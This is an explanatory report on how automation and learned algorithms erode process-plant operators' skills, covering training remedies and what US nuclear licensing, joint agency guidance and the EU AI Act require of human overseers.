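Human factors researchers call the feared trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people should perform worse when the automation fails because they have lost track of the situation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, reports that their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies supported all these predictions.

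Most of those studies used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system using four versions of a computer system, ranging from manual work to extensive automation. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

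In their reply, Wickens and colleagues make the serious objection that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A working system might well make it easier to deal with a stuck valve, but the experiment did not test what happens when the system stops working or gives wrong advice.

They also question the measure of situation awareness. It assessed whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' ratings of their own experience did fit the lumberjack effect. With eight crews in each condition, a real drop in performance could have gone undetected.

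Despite these objections, the experiment is still relevant to a common problem in plants, where equipment fails while the automation still works. The objections also don't strengthen the laboratory evidence about experts. Of the few studies in the meta-analysis that did not use students, Jamieson and Skraaning list only one that reported performance after a return to manual work. It tested air traffic controllers and showed no effect. So there is very little evidence either way about how experienced people perform when their automation has just failed.

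The dispute also concerns a shorter period than Bainbridge's argument about long-term knowledge. The nuclear experiment compared versions of a system among operators who were already qualified. It can't show whether a crew that manages a stuck valve well in its first week with a new procedure system would still do so after five years.

### Periods of manual operation

Some plants can avoid the problem. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping the process is simple and cheap, and Strobhar says people at some batch plants have accepted that nobody can run the process by hand any more. Large continuous plants usually can't shut down every time a controller fails, so their operators need a way to stay in practice.

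The most direct way to preserve operators' process knowledge is to let them control the plant manually for a short period in every shift, as Bainbridge suggests. This exercises their manual skill, refreshes their knowledge of how the plant responds and shows them its current state. It may also teach them something about the algorithm, because an operator who takes over a valve learns how much the controller had been adjusting it.

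How often operators practise matters if they lose skill as quickly as Henry's students did. Suppose a plant switches advanced control off for one week every three months, and that week fully restores the operators' skill. If their skill then declined as the students' did, they would spend about ten of the other twelve weeks at the lowest level. Switching it off for an hour during a shift would suit such a rapid decline better, and Strobhar mentions this as a possibility, but the centre had no data on how often operators need such practice. Strobhar also warns that this training can be very expensive because of the money lost while advanced control is off.

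Manual operation on a calm day is also limited because the operator sees only a healthy plant. It preserves the knowledge of normal behaviour that operators need to notice a fault, but gives them no practice in finding the cause. Operators may still value manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She links this to the confidence and status that come from being able to run a plant.

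### Simulators and refresher training

Simulators can give trainees faults to practise on. Bainbridge writes that a very basic simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but that fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Still pictures of a control panel can train people to recognise some faults, but only those that are visible once the readings have settled. On the example tank, a trainee could spot the partly blocked valve from a still picture because the valve is unusually far open. When the level sensor suddenly reads half a metre high, the readings look normal once they settle, so a trainee would have to see them change to recognise the fault.

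Short refreshers can slow the loss. Two experiments with 68 people each tested four kinds of refresher on the start-up procedure of a simulated process. Practising the procedure again and having to demonstrate it both helped people retain the skill, although demonstrating it took more mental effort. The other two, mentally rehearsing the steps and taking a test on them, were aimed at knowledge of the procedure and helped people retain it. These exercises preserve procedures, but an operator could do well in all four and still be unable to explain why the steps come in that order.

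More recent work covers the chemical industry, which has no refresher standard comparable to those in aviation and shipping. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) describes two field studies. In the first, 24 trainee chemical technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. They made fewer errors, responded faster and performed better in emergency scenarios. In the second, 45 people practised teamwork skills in three sessions of a game at work. The results are promising for emergency drills and teamwork, but both differ from diagnosing an unfamiliar fault from raw measurements.

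No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general strategies, using rare faults that the instructor knows about and the trainee doesn't. She finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Sauer and colleagues' heuristic rules for Swiss trainees were an attempt to teach such strategies. The rules improved diagnosis but made control somewhat worse.

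The Center for Operator Performance planned to test three remedies for the loss it had measured: simulator sessions, short videos or questions sent to operators while advanced control is running, and better graphics for the controllers. Questions could preserve knowledge of principles with the least effort if they are about causes, such as what a leak would do to the valve position. Better graphics would mainly help operators understand the algorithm. In a later interview, *The Missing Step in Operator Training?* (Chemical Processing, 2025), Strobhar also recommends realistic time limits, feedback on each person's performance and having operators teach one another.

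### Training with automation failures

Another approach is to let trainees experience the automation making mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, one group experienced faults that the aid missed, while the other only heard that the aid might fail.

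People who had experienced missed alarms checked the alarms more and overlooked fewer faults that the aid failed to report. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one. They had apparently learned that the alarms could miss faults, but did not extend this caution to the diagnoses. A course should therefore include wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms.

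The more pessimistic review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds that both experts and novices check automation too little, and concludes that simple practice cannot overcome this. It also concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent the errors people make when they rely on an imperfect decision aid. Bahner and colleagues' result is compatible with this if training reduces these errors without eliminating them.

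Operators should practice handling failures in a simulator rather than in the working plant. Bainbridge warns that if designers deliberately make a computer fail more often to keep people alert, operators will stop trusting it. Trainees also need to know that failures are far more frequent in a simulator than at work, or they may learn to distrust reliable alarms.

Training with automation failures can make operators cautious enough to check the plant, but they also need process knowledge to find a fault, and they must learn that another way.

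### What learned algorithms take over

Learned controllers remove practice just as conventional ones do. The one at ENEOS took over adjustments that operators had made roughly 30 times per eight-hour shift, so the operators have lost a frequent reminder of how the column responds. The Lamar figures come from students and a different kind of controller, so they can't be used to predict how much skill the ENEOS operators will lose, but they are a reason to measure it.

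Algorithms that recommend actions have a subtler effect. Evonik's operators can reject a recommended setting but no longer have to work one out. Bainbridge anticipated this too, writing that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent".

Learned algorithms could change diagnosis the most. A conventional level controller moves the valve, but the operator still has to work out why it moved. If a language model names the fault, that reasoning is automated too. An operator who always sees the model's answer first could lose diagnostic skill even in a plant with frequent faults, where Bainbridge expected the alarms to provide practice.

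Some new plants will also give operators fewer other ways to learn the process. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of future nuclear plants will have few physical cues to abnormal conditions and will depend entirely on displays. Strobhar's *Tasks to Activities* argues that future operators must still be able to say that an instruction seems like a bad idea. To do that, they need a view of the plant that doesn't come from the algorithm.

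Plants could also help protect operators' skill by withholding the algorithm's diagnosis until operators have made their own, at least when the fault is not urgent. Operators would then practise diagnosis on every minor fault, and the plant would have a record of how often they and the algorithm were right. Managers could also test operators on a simulator without the algorithm, both before the algorithm goes into service and every few months afterwards. If the scores fell, managers would know which skills to refresh.

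## What do regulators and official guidance ask operators to know?

The official texts on AI in industrial plants focus mainly on what the algorithm can do, how it fails and when to overrule it. Their requirements are less definite than a simulator test with the algorithm switched off, which a plant owner can choose to run. Nuclear licensing, by contrast, requires candidates to pass an examination and focuses on the plant itself. Some of the advice on AI is voluntary, and the European Union's binding rules on human oversight will not apply before December 2027.

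### Voluntary guidance for plants that use AI

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the first listed author. The guidance mainly covers learned algorithms, including language models, and its "owners and operators" are usually companies.

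The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misinterpret its outputs. They recommend teaching staff AI fundamentals so that staff can interpret and check those outputs. For example, the agencies suggest comparing an output with a vibration or temperature sensor, a voltage reading or a person's own senses. Staff should also know what to do when an output is wrong.

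This kind of check depends more on knowing the plant than on knowing AI. If an algorithm reports that the example tank is leaking, an operator can look for a puddle without knowing what a neural network is. But they do need to know where the water would go. They also need to know which sensors the algorithm uses, so they can check with a different one.

The guidance is more precise about errors. CISA and its partners consider it vital to understand the states in which an AI system can fail, how many false alarms and missed faults to expect, and the ratio of false alarms to real ones. From that ratio, operators using the detector described earlier would learn that most of its alarms are false. But the advice is for companies, and operators benefit only if their employer passes the figures on.

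The guidance recommends that operators ask for AI outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision, so that people can validate them. But it later describes the adequacy of explanation tools for operational technology as an open question. The later passage fits the mixed experimental evidence better. A company that follows only the earlier recommendation might treat a persuasive explanation as a check on the output.

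The agencies also want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They recommend thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control. Operators at ENEOS have a fallback of this kind because they can switch off the learned controller. Manual control works only if somebody can still run the process by hand, and the guidance does not specify how much practice that takes.

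### Which plants does the EU AI Act cover?

The AI Act is the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its main duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system in a process plant can be high-risk either as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which the Act lists in Annex III, or as part of a product covered by one of the safety laws in Annex I.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six infrastructure uses in Annex III: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. AI in a waterworks or power station can therefore come under Annex III, but refining and chemical production are not on the list. AI in a refinery might still be high-risk through Annex I, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment.

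The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The definition excludes systems used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as optimizing performance, automation or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

Applying this test takes process knowledge. Suppose a learned controller adjusts the level in a tank of flammable liquid to save energy. If its failure could overfill the tank and start a fire, the controller is probably a safety component, even though its purpose is efficiency. The answer might change if a separate interlock reliably shut off the feed, so whoever classifies the controller has to know what else would prevent an overfill.

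Systems that only inform operators are harder to classify. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, draft guidelines from the European Commission would cover AI in critical infrastructure only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and would exclude functions that merely inform or optimize. The draft could seem to exclude a leak detector that alerts an operator, but the amended law would cover the detector if the operator relies on it, because a missed leak could then endanger people. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the amendment became law.

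An Annex III system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a minor task, such as preparing information for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would not extend this exemption to a system that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case. By that reasoning, software that finds the relevant page of a plant manual might be exempt, but a language model that identifies the fault and recommends moving a valve would not be.

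### What the Act requires of the people in charge

Article 4, on "AI literacy", has been in force since February 2025 and applies to almost all AI systems. At first, companies that supplied or used AI had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since the amendment, they have only had to take measures to support that literacy, taking into account each person's knowledge and the setting. The European Union added that companies need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. An introductory course might therefore satisfy the duty even if some operators learned little from it.

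Article 14 requires the supplier to design and deliver a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table paraphrases these from the European Commission's *Article 14* and applies each to the example tank.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example | Main knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The leak detector misses a leak of 1 t/h | Algorithm |
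| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Silence from the detector doesn't prove that the tank is sound | Algorithm |
| Interpret its output correctly | A high score means unfamiliar readings, which may have a harmless cause | Both |
| Disregard or override the output | The alarm began when a crew fitted a larger outlet valve | Process |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | After switching off a learned controller, put the valve where the level stays safe | Process |

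The Act does not mention process knowledge, but an operator could hardly do the last two things without it. Stopping the algorithm may not leave the plant in a safe state. For example, a stop button might freeze the outlet valve at 50 per cent, which keeps the level at 2.0 m while the feed is 20 t/h. If the feed then rises to 25 t/h, the level climbs by half a metre an hour and the high alarm sounds after 36 minutes.

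Article 14 requires the supplier to make it possible for people to understand the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A plant owner could reasonably read "competence" as including knowledge of the plant, but the article does not say so explicitly.

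### When the duties start

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Neither article therefore binds the owner of a waterworks or a power station in December 2026.

Many systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates, because a high-risk system already in service will come under them only if its design changes significantly. According to the European Union, this exception also covers further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may affect publicly run waterworks. For learned algorithms already in service, whether the rules apply could depend on whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

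The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. By August 2028, the Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's separate machinery law. These must reflect several of the Act's articles, including Article 14 but not Article 26. The machinery rules may therefore ensure that a system can be overseen, but leave out the duty to put a competent person in charge of it.

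### What a nuclear licence tests

In the United States, people who operate a reactor's controls need an individual licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The licensing rules, in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, have long required a written examination and an operating test. The written examination covers reactor theory, heat transfer and fluid flow, the plant's systems, and its normal and emergency procedures. In the operating test, candidates must interpret instrument readings and alarms and respond to them. Licensed operators take further tests at regular intervals.

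The syllabus covers the plant's controls, including their signals, interlocks and failure modes, so knowing the plant includes knowing how its conventional automation behaves. An examiner could treat a learned controller the same way and ask which sensors it uses and what happens when one fails.

An examination can reveal only the gaps that examiners think to test for. The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed, yet their rule about the pressurizer level misled them. The training experiments suggest that questions about the plant's own systems predict who can find a fault better than questions about general theory do.

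The NRC also sponsors research on automation in control rooms. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues explain in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* that much of the NRC's human factors guidance is based on experiments in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and on qualitative experience from plants. Only a limited amount is based on experiments in a nuclear setting. Their two simulator studies add to the nuclear evidence, but the report is research, not regulatory guidance.

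### The requirements side by side

| Source | About the process | About the algorithm | About independent checking | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners | Keep manual skills and define safe limits | AI fundamentals, failure states, false alarms and missed faults | Other sensors and human senses | No |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Nothing specific | AI literacy, with no set level | Nothing specific | Yes, since February 2025 |
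| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing specific, though overriding safely requires it | Capacities, limits, meaning of outputs, risk of over-reliance | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, but no method is set | On suppliers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | "Competence", undefined | "Training", undefined | Monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions | On companies using high-risk systems, from the same dates |
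| US nuclear licensing | Theory, plant systems and procedures | Signals, interlocks and failure modes of control systems | Interpreting instruments and alarms in the operating test | Yes |
| O'Hara and colleagues, for the NRC | Help operators tell a plant failure from an automation failure | Goals, abilities and limitations | Compare the automation's activity with the plant around it | No |

Only the joint guidance, which companies don't have to follow, includes a way to check a learned algorithm's output. The binding rules on AI focus more on what overseers should understand than on how they could tell when the algorithm is wrong.

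### Could anyone test whether an operator meets them?

Inspectors cannot easily establish whether an operator is competent when the law does not define competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but will find it much harder to confirm that operators understand the system's limits and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it.

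Technical standards could make the duties more specific, but most are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on how AI suppliers manage quality, and were still developing the others.

The joint guidance is also vague in places. In its fictional example, a company wants AI to predict the failure of an industrial generator. The targets are to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, but false alarms need only be "rare". A numerical limit on false alarms would help the operator who has to respond to them.

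A plant could turn several of the requirements into tests:

| Requirement | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Know the error rates | Give the rate of faults, misses and false alarms, and ask how many of the next 100 alarms are likely to be real |
| Check against other sensors | Make one of the algorithm's sensors drift in a simulator, and see whether the operator consults an independent one |
| Avoid over-reliance | Mix wrong diagnoses with correct ones, and count how many of each the operator accepts |
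| Stop the system safely | Measure whether the process stays within limits for an hour after the operator switches the algorithm off |
| Understand AI fundamentals | None until somebody specifies the topics |

The logs that Article 26 requires could supplement these tests by recording how operators responded to real outputs. But six months of logs may not be enough in a plant where serious faults occur once every few years.

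### Which requirements have experimental support?

Some evidence supports teaching operators how an algorithm fails, at least when they experience the failures in training. Bahner and colleagues found that people checked more after experiencing missed alarms in training than after only a warning, so a written list of failure states may achieve less than a simulator session in which they occur.

Evidence for the requirement to "remain aware" of over-reliance is weaker. One review concluded that instructions do not prevent people from relying too much on imperfect decision aids. In the NRC's research, Watkins and colleagues found that participants' general tendency to trust automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and judged it. They suggest that targeted training might help people who expect automation to be perfect, but they did not test such training.

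General lessons on AI have little direct support. Participants in the drone experiment often followed wrong verdicts despite their experience with AI, so a company should not treat a general AI course as proof that its operators can catch mistakes.

When one sensor is faulty, checking another can reveal a conflict like the one between the gauges at Toledo. None of the experiments described earlier measured how much training operators to do this improves fault detection. The check also takes time, which operators may not have during an alarm flood.

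A rule that only requires human involvement lets the designer decide what form it takes, and that choice affects how the work feels. Watkins and colleagues compared two arrangements in simulated emergency procedures at a nuclear plant. In one, the automation waited for the operator's consent before acting. In the other, which is more automated, it acted unless the operator objected. Operators responded faster on some tasks under the second arrangement, but it did not consistently reduce their workload, and in some scenarios it increased their sense of time pressure.

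The advice to maintain manual skills fits the loss of skill that researchers measured among students using advanced process control. Nuclear licensing at least requires repeated testing, but the joint guidance and the AI Act don't specify how often operators need to practise.
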